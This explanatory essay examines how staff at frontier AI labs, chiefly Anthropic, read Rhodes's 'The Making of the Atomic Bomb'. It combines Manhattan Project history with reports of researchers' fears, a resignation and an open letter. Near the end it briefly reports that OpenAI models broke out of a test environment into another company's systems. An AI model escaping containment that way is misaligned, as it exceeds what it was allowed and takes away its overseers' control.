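# How staff at frontier AI labs read the history of the atomic bomb

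## The making of the bomb and the book about it

Since 2023, reporters have described staff at Anthropic, and to a lesser degree at other frontier AI labs, reading histories of the atomic bomb as guides to their own situation. The book they name most often is Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), a long account of the physics, the physicists and the secret wartime programme that led to Hiroshima. Readers at the labs have taken lessons from it about dread and responsibility, whether anyone can stop a technology once it is possible, and how closely to work with governments. To judge those lessons, a reader needs some knowledge of what happened between 1933 and 1946 and which parts Rhodes covered at length.

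A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, which can write, program and reason across many subjects. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020 over safety and trust in its leadership, and started a company that builds the same kind of system.

### The history in dates

Most of the dates below come from the US Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* and the department's short history, Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010). The exception is 1933, which relies on Szilard's recollection.

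| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1933 | Leo Szilard, in London, thinks of a nuclear chain reaction |
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, discover that uranium nuclei can split (fission) |
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein, with Szilard's help, writes to President Roosevelt about the possibility of uranium bombs |
| June to September 1942 | The US Army takes over the work and puts Leslie Groves in charge |
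| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| Spring 1943 | Scientists gather at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to design the bomb |
| 7 May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| 16 July 1945 | Los Alamos scientists set off the first bomb, in the Trinity test |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| June 1946 | The United States proposes international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union objects |
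| August 1946 | President Truman signs a law moving the bomb from the Army to a civilian commission |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |

In 1933 physicists knew that the atomic nucleus held a great deal of energy, but they had no practical way to release it. They were firing protons at nuclei, but both are positively charged and repel each other, so even fast protons scored a direct hit only about once in a million tries. Ernest Rutherford, who ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, called the idea of useful atomic energy "moonshine".

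Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin that spring to escape the Nazis, found the remark annoying. His biographer William Lanouette tells the story in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *William Lanouette's Interview* (2014). Szilard walked round Bloomsbury for a week or two thinking about the problem, and the answer came to him at a traffic light on Southampton Row. The neutron, discovered the year before, has no charge, so the nucleus does not repel it. If an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, those two would free four, the four would free eight, and the energy would grow with them. Szilard also saw that the material had to be bulky and compact enough to catch the neutrons before they escaped into the air, which is the idea of a critical mass. He did not know which element would work, but when he patented the scheme the next spring he listed uranium as one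 possibility, along with indium and beryllium.

The chain reaction can power a weapon because the number of nuclei splitting doubles with each generation. Rhodes told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *Richard Rhodes*, that a city-destroying explosion takes about eighty generations. Eighty doublings come to 2⁸⁰, or roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ split nuclei, the number of atoms in about half a kilogram of uranium. The last few doublings release nearly all of the energy.

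Szilard had also been reading fiction. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, written in 1913, describes an atomic war that destroys the world's great cities. In another interview, Joseph Walker's *Richard Rhodes*, Rhodes described the novel's bombs, which keep exploding and which a man in the back of a biplane throws over the side by hand. Walker asked how likely it was that Szilard would have thought of the chain reaction without Wells. "It's very hard to say," Rhodes answered. It is also hard to say how a book about bombs affected the people who read it.

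The element turned out to be uranium. Hahn and Strassmann fired neutrons at it and unexpectedly found barium, an element roughly half its weight. Lise Meitner, a physicist and former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the nucleus had broken in two. Fermi had produced the same reaction in 1934 without recognising it. Each split usually releases two neutrons, which was what Szilard had needed. Journals published the findings openly and newspapers ran headlines about them. One of Robert Oppenheimer's students told Rhodes that within a week of the news reaching Berkeley, there was a rough drawing of a bomb on Oppenheimer's blackboard.

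After that, building a bomb was mostly a manufacturing problem. Only one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, the kind that sustains the reaction. It is chemically identical to the rest and differs from it in mass by about one percent, so separating the two is very slow. According to Gosling, a single laboratory instrument of the 1940 type would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram. The other route was plutonium, a new element that forms inside a reactor, and nobody had yet built a reactor. The work therefore required factories and the Army. The secret US-led programme, which had British and Canadian partners, came to be known as the Manhattan Project. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak and had spent some $2.2 billion by the end of the war.

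When people at the labs talk about this history, they mention Leslie Groves, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Niels Bohr as well as Szilard. Groves, the Army engineer who had built the Pentagon, ran the whole project from September 1942. Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, directed the Los Alamos laboratory under him. Bohr, the Danish physicist whose model of the atom his younger colleagues had learned as students, escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and went to Los Alamos. He urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the world about the bomb before it started an arms race, but they refused in September 1944.

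Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he left in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and was the only scientist to leave for moral reasons. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Rhodes mistakenly told Patel that Rotblat left in May 1945, on hearing of Germany's defeat. The error changes the story a little, because Rotblat left while the war against Hitler was still going on.

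He was right about Germany. Fear of a German bomb had driven the refugee physicists from the start, and the fear was reasonable, since fission had been discovered in Berlin and the Allies had almost no intelligence on what followed. But the German programme never got beyond the laboratory and, according to Gosling, had foundered by the middle of 1942, before Groves was appointed. The Allies learned this only in 1944, when they sent an intelligence mission to investigate. Germany surrendered two months before the first bomb was ready to test. Some of the project's scientists protested against using the bomb on Japan, without success.

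The Hiroshima bomb killed 70,000 people at once and the Nagasaki bomb 40,000. Gosling's official short history for the government puts the Hiroshima toll, including later deaths from radiation sickness, at 140,000 by the end of 1945 and 200,000 after five years. It puts the Nagasaki toll at 70,000 by January 1946 and 140,000 eventually. Rhodes is one of the sources for those numbers, and the history cites his book in more than a dozen notes, so agreement between the two books is weaker confirmation than it looks.

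Two debates followed over who should control the bomb. In the one at the United Nations, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for an international authority that would run all dangerous atomic work and license and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its own bombs in stages, starting each stage only once the earlier controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and refused to give up its veto over penalties. Neither side changed its position in six months of talks, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

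The domestic dispute was over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic research. Many scientists had accepted military control during the war, but they organised against a bill that would have continued it in peacetime. They won, and the law Truman signed in August 1946 gave the project's assets to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, though it kept the government's monopoly. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two science administrators who had led the early work, had warned in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

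### Rhodes's history

Rhodes was a journalist and novelist when he began the book. His only training in physics was a Yale course that he and his classmates called "Physics for Poets", but he said he managed because the early papers in nuclear physics were so clearly written. He talked or corresponded with 21 participants and used recorded oral histories for many others. The hardback is 886 pages long. I. I. Rabi, a Nobel laureate who had advised the Manhattan Project, called it "an epic worthy of Milton". The book won the 1988 Pulitzer Prize for general nonfiction and a National Book Award.

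*The Making of the Atomic Bomb* has nineteen chapters in three parts, and the nine chapters of the first part cover the years before work on the bomb began. *Beyond Oppenheimer* (2023), a review, notes that the book opens with Szilard and his idea. The first chapter is called "Moonshine", after Rutherford's remark, and the ninth ends with fission. The chapters in between tell the story of early twentieth-century physics through the people who did it. Physics was a small, international field, and a young man who wanted to learn a technique travelled to the city where its master worked. Patel estimates that this material makes up a third of the book and thinks it is the best history of science he has read on the period.

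*The Making of the Atomic Bomb* tells its story through the people involved. The anecdotes in a reader's write-up on the blog Diagonal Argument are typical of the details readers remember. At the first reactor in Chicago, a physicist stood by with an axe, feeling foolish, ready to cut the rope that held up an emergency control rod. Groves needed thousands of tons of silver for wiring because copper was short, and the Treasury sent him a frosty note explaining that it measured silver in troy ounces. Bohr had said early on that nobody could make a bomb without turning the whole country into a factory. When he reached Los Alamos, he said "You have done just that" to Edward Teller, who later became the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb.

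Historians liked the book, but Barton Hacker, reviewing it in 1990, complained that institutions hardly figure in it. Grants and prizes appear without explanation when a scientist needs one, and "conducting experiments fills many more pages than building production plants." Barton Bernstein called the book compelling but thought that Rhodes sometimes sacrificed important material for vivid detail. Robert Seidel disagreed, and judged that one could ask little more of a professional historian. Hacker seems right about the balance between experiments and production. Gosling, telling the same story in about a hundred pages, calls the project "as much a triumph of engineering as of science" and credits Groves and the DuPont engineer Crawford Greenewalt as well as Fermi and Bohr. Readers who know the bomb mainly from Rhodes have seen it through brilliant scientists making choices in laboratories,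 and may well overestimate how much those scientists could decide.

The last part has only two chapters, "Trinity", about the test, and "Tongues of Fire", about the bombings. "Tongues of Fire" mostly leaves out the scientists and quotes survivors at length about the burns, the thirst and the walk out of the city. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist who reviewed the book in 1988, found these pages "excruciating". Their placement is surely deliberate, because by then the reader has spent more than 650 pages hoping, half-consciously, that the bomb will work.

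The book ends there, apart from an epilogue. Its main narrative mostly leaves out the failed plan for international control, the hydrogen bomb and the decades when the world had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Rhodes later covered some of this in *Dark Sun* (1995), a book about the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet spies that was a finalist for the 1996 Pulitzer Prize in History.

Two books by other writers turn up in the same circles. *American Prometheus* (2005), by Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin, is a biography of Oppenheimer that follows him past Los Alamos to the 1954 hearing at which the government revoked his security clearance. Christopher Nolan based his 2023 film *Oppenheimer* on it. *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) is Daniel Ellsberg's account of the American plans for nuclear war that he worked on before he leaked the Pentagon Papers.

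## What is reported about reading at the labs

The evidence that people at AI labs read these books comes from about half a dozen published reports. Most are a sentence or two in an article about something else, and nobody seems to have surveyed lab staff about what they read. The reporters' access varied widely, so some reports deserve more weight than others.

### The reports since 2023

The earliest report that staff at a lab were reading Rhodes's history comes from Kevin Roose (2023), in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*. Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, spent several weeks at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, at the company's invitation, as the staff prepared to release Claude 2. He interviewed executives, talked to engineers and researchers, and sat in on product meetings. The company had 160 employees. Roose wrote that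 some of them compared themselves to Oppenheimer, and added in parentheses that Rhodes's history "is a popular book among the company's employees."

Roose wrote nothing else about the book, so it is unclear how he knew it was popular or how many people had read it. "Popular" could mean that half the company had read it or that a few people often mentioned it. The staff also knew what he was there to write about. Roose said they were more interested in scaring him than in showing him a sunny future, and he mentioned some critics' suspicion that AI labs talk up the danger as a form of marketing. People discussing their fears with a reporter will probably bring up the atomic bomb. Still, the remark is probably true, because several weeks is long enough to notice what people read, and Roose had little reason to exaggerate a detail so incidental to his story.

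Roose's article appeared on 11 July 2023, ten days before Nolan's *Oppenheimer* opened in American cinemas. Many people with no connection to AI were reading about Los Alamos that summer. In The Atlantic the same month, Charlie Warzel called Rhodes's book something close to scripture for AI researchers who think their work could kill everyone. He did not name a company or say how many researchers he meant. WIRED then quoted The Atlantic, so the two articles count as one report.

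In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was a guest on The Ezra Klein Show, a New York Times podcast that asks its guests to recommend books. The notes to the episode, *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, list his choices: Rhodes's history, the *Expanse* series of space novels by James S. A. Corey, and Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, on the outbreak of the First World War. This is better evidence than Roose's parenthesis because it concerns a named reader who chose the title himself in public, though it supports a narrower claim. Guests with a large audience may choose books to make a point, so the list is at least as good a guide to what Amodei wanted other people to read as to what he enjoyed. Writers who have since said that Amodei recommends Rhodes's book may have had this list in mind.

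He confirmed it two years later to Emily Chang of Bloomberg, whose film *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* came out on 10 June 2026. Chang interviewed him at the company's headquarters on 30 April, according to a photo caption in Egypt Independent. In the opening scene, as they admire the office library, Chang asks whether he is a big reader. He says he reads a lot in general but has not had much time for it over the last year or so. Near the end, she says she understands that *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* is one of his favourite books, and he replies, "That is correct." When she asks whether he sees parallels between himself and Oppenheimer, he says he identified most with Szilard.

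Chang brought up the book and Amodei only agreed, which would be weak evidence without the Klein list. But Amodei preferred a physicist whom few people know unless they have read a book like Rhodes's. Someone who only wanted to sound serious about AI could easily have talked about Oppenheimer, the subject of a famous film. It seems safe to say that Amodei has read the book and that it stayed with him.

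The most detailed and most recent report is an August 2026 article by Cory Weinberg in The Information, a technology news site, about a visit to Rhodes's house in West Seattle. Weinberg reported that in late 2025 Rhodes and his wife went to San Francisco to speak to Anthropic's employee book club, which had ordered 100 copies of the book. Rhodes, who was 89 when the article appeared, gave the club a calmer view of new technology than many of its members probably hold. He had never met Amodei, the company's best-known reader of the book, so Amodei either missed the talk or did not introduce himself.

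This is the best available evidence about the staff rather than the chief executive, and it includes a number. Employees organised the event for themselves, not for a journalist, and the public learned of it only months later, from a reporter who had talked to the speaker.

### What a hundred copies can show

Weinberg did not compare the order with the company's size, but two other figures allow a rough estimate. Roose reported that Anthropic had 160 employees in July 2023, and Amodei told Chang in April 2026 that he had 3,000 people. If the company already had 3,000 employees when the book club met, 100 copies would have been enough for 3.3 percent of them.

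Anthropic was smaller than that in late 2025. It grew from 160 to 3,000 employees in a little under 34 months, which at a steady rate means doubling about every eight months. At that rate, it would have had roughly 1,900 employees at the start of December 2025, and the order would have provided about one copy for every nineteen of them, or a little over 5 percent. Hiring is rarely that steady, but if the true figure was 1,500, the share rises only to 6.7 percent. For the order to cover even a quarter of the staff, Anthropic would have needed to have only 400 employees and then grow more than sevenfold by April.

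The number of copies could overstate or understate the number of readers. Some employees must have owned the book already or preferred another format. (One enthusiast outside the company recommended the Kindle edition because the printed book is too big to carry around.) Others will have taken a copy and given up during the nine chapters of early physics. A hundred copies is still a lot for a voluntary club reading a book of nearly 900 pages. It shows that a sizeable group was interested enough to sign up, but it is very weak evidence about the other 95% of employees.

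The same growth limits how far Roose's remark applies to the company today. Even if all 160 people he counted had stayed, they would have made up about 5 percent of the staff by April 2026. The book could have been a favourite among the early employees and unknown to most later hires, or the later hires could have learned of it from them. The published reports don't establish which is true.

Still, the claims have grown stronger over the years. In 2023 Roose called the book popular. In 2026 The Information called it "essential reading" for Anthropic's employees, which suggests everyone is expected to have read it. The article reports only a club, an order and a talk, and an employee could skip all three. Raymond Uzwyshyn writes in a personal essay about the company that "copies have been reported lying on Anthropic's coffee tables", but he names no one who saw them. He also says Amodei repeatedly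 urges the book on colleagues and interviewers. The two occasions on record are the list Amodei gave Klein and his answer to Chang, and Chang was the one urging the book. The coffee-table reports may well be true, but repeating such claims makes a few observations look like many.

Amodei trained as a physicist, as did his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Physicists have recommended Rhodes to one another since the 1980s because it is a prize-winning book about physicists, so a company with many of them on its staff would have copies whatever it made. To show that AI workers read the book *because* they see themselves in it, someone would have to show that they read it more than people with similar training elsewhere, and nobody has made that comparison. The comparisons with Oppenheimer that Roose heard suggest that at least some of them do see themselves in it.

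### The library and the other favourites

Visitors to Anthropic tend to mention its library. Chang's film begins there. David Stiepleman of the investment firm Sixth Street interviewed Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, in the library for the firm's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*. She told him that the room reflected the company's roots in research. Gintare Zukauskaite, a Stanford business student who also interviewed her, called the library huge and said that it held fiction as well as technical books. By receiving interviewers there, Anthropic helps create the impression that it is a company of readers, though that doesn't make the impression false.

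In a round of quick questions, part of an interview that McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school, Zukauskaite asked Daniela Amodei for the favourite book she had found in the office library. Amodei named one about the First World War rather than the atomic bomb. She said she had not discovered a new favourite, but the shelves had reminded her of an old one, *The Guns of August*. She had first read it at about the time she left college, and she reread it using the library's copy. She called it an important study of the individual people and personalities that led to the war.

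When asked about books, Anthropic's president named one by Tuchman and did not mention the bomb. This is a weaker counterexample than it appears, because her brother had recommended the same book to Klein two years earlier, alongside Rhodes, and readers often come to the two for similar reasons. Tuchman describes governments that drifted into a catastrophe few of them wanted, and President Kennedy had her book in mind during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The siblings seem to share a taste for histories of disaster in which particular people made the difference. Reporters who mention only Rhodes have picked the title that best fits an article about AI.

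Boris Cherny, the engineer behind Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, is a better counterexample, because he credited science fiction, not the history of Los Alamos, with showing him the danger. He was living in rural Japan when a chatbot first amazed him. He told Chang that he wanted to be part of the work, and that as "such a big sci-fi reader" he knew how badly the technology could go. Dario Amodei also told her that he had been interested in science fiction as a boy, and one of his three recommendations to Klein was a series of novels. Fiction is part of the bomb's history too, since Szilard had been reading H. G. Wells. It is quite possible that more people at the labs learned to worry about AI from novels than from Rhodes, and that journalists have written less about the novels because nobody is surprised that programmers read science fiction.

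### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Nearly everything above concerns Anthropic. Little is reported about the other frontier labs, and most of it is about people who had not yet joined or had already left.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, read Rhodes's history on holiday in the summer of 2023. He wrote in *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) that he had heard great things about the book and found it as good as people said. His post opens with two letters, one from 1939 in which Einstein told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium would almost certainly become possible in the near future, and one from 1942 in which the Soviet physicist Georgi Flerov complained to Stalin that the main argument against uranium was that it "would be too good" if the problem could be solved. Barak later went to work at OpenAI. The post is good evidence that a future employee had read the book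 carefully and that his acquaintances were recommending it, but not of what people read inside OpenAI.

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would end up running an AI programme like the Manhattan Project. According to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, reading Rhodes had been popular for a couple of years and became especially so after those essays.

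There are even fewer reports about reading at Google DeepMind. The obvious places to look for more are two long books of reporting, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, about OpenAI, and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, about DeepMind and its founder Demis Hassabis. The lack of reports does not show that people at these labs don't read about the bomb. Anthropic let a columnist spend weeks inside the company, its chief executive answers questions about his favourite books, and its book club invited an author who was willing to talk about it afterwards. That openness may explain the imbalance in the reports as much as any difference in what people read.

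### How the history reached the people the labs hire

By the time Roose visited Anthropic, the atomic bomb was already a standard case study in the circles from which the labs recruit safety researchers. Many people in those circles came through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Its members were among the first to take seriously the idea that AI might destroy humanity, and some took jobs at AI labs to prevent it. Roose found traces of the movement at all the major labs, most of all at Anthropic, where many early hires belonged to it and much of the early money came from its wealthy supporters. Both Amodeis rejected the label but told him they had some sympathy with the movement's ideas.

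The siblings have close personal ties to the movement. In 2016 they shared a group house with Holden Karnofsky, whom Daniela later married. Karnofsky was then setting up Open Philanthropy, which became the movement's largest grant-maker. In the longer version of Chang's interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Dario, a biologist at the time, recalled advising Open Philanthropy on research worth funding.

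*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) is the most thorough attempt to learn from the bomb. Its author, Toby Ord, is a philosopher at Oxford and one of the founders of effective altruism. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, published the study in November 2022, eight months before Roose's article. Ord wanted to give people who work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology a worked example of a technology that changed the world. He chose the bomb partly because historians have documented it so well, and partly because five great powers (the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union) tried to build one during the same war. Their programs are something like a natural experiment, because comparing where each country got stuck suggests which steps were hard and which were easy.

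Ord began by drawing a tree of everything a bomb required. A country needed all three things at the top: the basic concepts (fission and the chain reaction), a major political commitment, and a programme to develop the weapon. The weapon could use either uranium-235 or plutonium, and each option branched into further materials, methods and designs. He then graded every step from easy to extreme, judging by how long it took and how many countries failed at it.

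The chain reaction gets a low grade for difficulty, which may surprise readers of heroic biographies. For years only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of it, but once physicists heard about fission, three more people had the idea independently within about a week. Political commitment was scarce. After Einstein's letter, the American effort spent most of three years under a slow and badly run committee, whose head, Lyman Briggs, filed away an important British report without showing it to his scientists. The report reached people who would act on it only after a visit from Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before it made a serious commitment and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

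Ord also gives the example of centrifuges, an obvious way to separate light uranium from heavy. The wartime teams that tried them ran into practical problems and turned to other methods. After the war, small teams made fairly minor changes and got centrifuges working about fifty times as efficiently as the alternatives. Ord thinks the American and Soviet engineers had settled on a basic design too early and then only tinkered with it. The tone here is very different from the mood Roose described at Anthropic. Most of Ord's material is advice about managing a large project, which would be useful both to someone who wanted to build a dangerous technology and to someone who wanted to control it.

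Ord saw limits to the comparison. He pointed out that the world of 2022 was not on the brink of total war, that AI is not a weapon, and that its developers might well be companies or even open academic groups, rather than governments as in the 1940s. He also thought luck plays a large part in how such projects turn out, so the same history run again might end differently. He asked readers to treat the history of the bomb as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and not as a map. Some of these caveats now hold less well. The American government and the leading labs talk openly about a race with China, and the Pentagon uses Anthropic's models to help choose targets.

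Ord's study also introduced Rhodes's work to people who had never read the book. Nine of its first twenty footnotes cite Rhodes, six of them *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and three the sequel, *Dark Sun*. Ord thanked Ian Goodfellow, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google, for comments on a draft. This is another small sign of interest beyond Anthropic, though it does not show that Goodfellow had read Rhodes.

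Patel released his podcast interview with Rhodes on 23 May 2023, about seven weeks before Roose's article. It runs for more than two and a half hours, and the first topic in the show notes is the resemblance between progress in AI and the Manhattan Project. The notes describe both as a "potentially apocalyptic technology" that people were developing in "an uncertain arms-race situation". Patel has a large following among AI researchers, and he was telling them how to interpret the book before most of the press had noticed they were reading it.

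Members of the movement's web forum read many books about nuclear weapons besides Rhodes's. *Notes on The Bomb* is a reader's write-up of a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan on how American presidents and generals planned for nuclear war. The writer read it on another member's recommendation and compares it with several other books on nuclear war. Daniel Ellsberg recommended another of Kaplan's books on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist group that gives career advice and has steered many people towards AI safety. Someone who came to a lab by that route could easily have read two or three books about nuclear weapons before starting work, so an employee with a copy of Rhodes on their desk may have owned it before joining.

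Some of these readers think their friends have chosen the wrong book. *Notes on Dark Sun* recommends Rhodes's sequel as the closer match for AI in the 2020s, because in the period it covers, physicists had already shown that the technology worked and the United States was scaling it up. The country was also competing with a communist rival, secrets were leaking from its leading laboratory, and the weapon designers were short of computing power.

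## Dread and the case for stopping, leaving or protesting

Readers can easily see Rhodes's history as a tragedy in which able and mostly decent people built something terrible, realized too late what it was, and could not undo it. The Anthropic employees who compared themselves to Oppenheimer in 2023 seem to have read it this way, since Roose described them as weighing moral choices about a technology that could change the course of history.

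The story fits some of the physicists badly. Szilard thought of weapons almost as soon as he thought of the chain reaction. His biographer told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that he went to the British Army with a weapon that would "make warfare obsolete". Szilard feared that German scientists would have the same idea, so an Oxford physicist then helped him put the patent under military secrecy. Bohr was warning of an arms race a year before the first test. Doubts about dropping the bomb on a city did come late, when the people who had them no longer controlled it. Lab staff who are afraid today still have some say over what they are building.

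### What staff have said about their fear

Roose wrote that the people he met at Anthropic were scared "at a deep, existential level" of building powerful models and releasing them to a public that might do terrible things with them. Jared Kaplan told him that some of them expected systems as capable as a college-educated person within five to ten years.

By 2026 the fear was about the near future and about the models themselves. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his statement in full. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving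 superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it may kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit to the same fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to do it themselves.

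He was milder in the interviews that followed. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Coxon told WIRED that Anthropic was much the more responsible of the two companies and was not currently cutting corners on safety. He told CNN that current AI did not threaten civilisation. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he considered the safety work at both companies genuine but inadequate given the pressure on it. These remarks are hard to reconcile with his statement that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he thinks that taking part in the race is itself irresponsible, which does seem to be his view.

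Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes two of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend (alignment science), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research on how people can supervise very capable models, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". None of the three resigned with Coxon. The writer Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation, and his *Anthropic Just Threatened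 to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* uses Hubinger's post as its main example.

Critics have long suspected that talk of extinction is a way to sell AI. Coxon, at least, had little to gain from it. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested. Goedecke notes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that people in this circle were publishing the same warning by 2008, when it sounded like science fiction and nobody had a chatbot to promote. Fears that old are probably sincere, even if companies later use them in marketing.

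Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" covers too many people, though. Six weeks before he resigned, he and more than 1,100 other employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and seventy of them added public comments. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that the debate inside the companies was whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four. But Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. All of these people were worried enough to sign, so their colleagues who did not sign are presumably calmer on average.

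### What the bomb's builders did with their doubts

Rotblat had misgivings before he reached Los Alamos. In a 1985 article that Miller (2005) quotes, he recalled convincing himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never imagined that the Allies would use it, even against Germany. At Los Alamos he came to doubt that the Germans could build one, but he kept working in case they had found a shortcut. He says in the biography *Joseph Rotblat* that he "was very unhappy about having to work on it". He resigned when he learned, near the end of 1944, that the Germans had given up long before.

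*Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the Pugwash movement of scientists that Rotblat later founded, describes what happened when he left. Security officers had compiled a thick dossier portraying him as a spy with a contact in Santa Fe. His belongings vanished on the train journey home. The authorities forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going, and they heard instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He was worried about her, which made it a good cover story. The one scientist who left on moral grounds therefore set no example to the others, because they did not know his reason. He later told The Independent that he felt devastated when the bomb fell on Hiroshima, and "angry rather than guilty".

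The organised protests came from the Chicago laboratory, which had finished most of its work on reactors and plutonium by early 1945. Its scientists had time to think about what would happen next, while those at Los Alamos were still working at full speed. James Franck, a German refugee with a Nobel Prize, had joined the project on condition that he could give his views on the bomb's use to someone senior. In June 1945 he chaired a committee of seven, including Szilard, and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of its report. The committee argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for any agreement to control the weapon. It proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations first, in a desert or on a barren island.

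Franck took the report to Washington and left it for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. A committee that Stimson chaired had already recommended, on 1 June, using the bomb on Japan without warning. On 16 June its four scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

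On 12 July, four days before the first test, Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, asked 150 of its scientists which of five courses of action they preferred.

| What the United States should do | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring a prompt surrender at the lowest cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
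| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese observers present, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People on any side of the debate could cite these numbers, since 61 percent chose some military use in Japan and 85 percent chose something other than immediate full use. The most popular answer, a "military demonstration in Japan," was also the vaguest, because it could mean a naval base, an empty bay or a city. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago work and had been one of the four advisers in June, told the Army that it matched his own preference. Only 19 of the 150 wanted no military use at all, so even in the most rebellious part of the project, most of the scientists were arguing about how to use the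 bomb.

Szilard meanwhile petitioned President Truman in early July to rule out using the bomb in that phase of the war, and 59 people signed. He then wrote a milder version, dated 17 July, asking Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Seventy people, including Szilard, signed it. Oppenheimer would not let it circulate at Los Alamos.

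Szilard sent the petition through official channels to avoid breaking secrecy, and they were slow. It reached Groves on 25 July, the day the Army issued the order to bomb. Groves kept it until 1 August and then passed it to Stimson's office, where it stayed. Truman, who was in Germany meeting Stalin, almost certainly never saw it. The petition's main condition was that the surrender terms be made public "in detail" and that Japan refuse them. Even if Truman had read it, he could have replied that he had met this condition, because the Allies published terms on 26 July and Japan turned them down. Szilard would have disputed that the terms were detailed. After the war he tried to publish the petition, and the Army classified it.

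These scientists' protests had failed when only officials could read them, but they had more success once they could speak in public. Scientists from Chicago were prominent in the 1945–46 campaign that defeated the bill for military control of atomic research. Rabinowitch helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where Rotblat told his story forty years later.

### The letter of July 2026

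*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. The list includes 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August, Willison put the total at 1,324.

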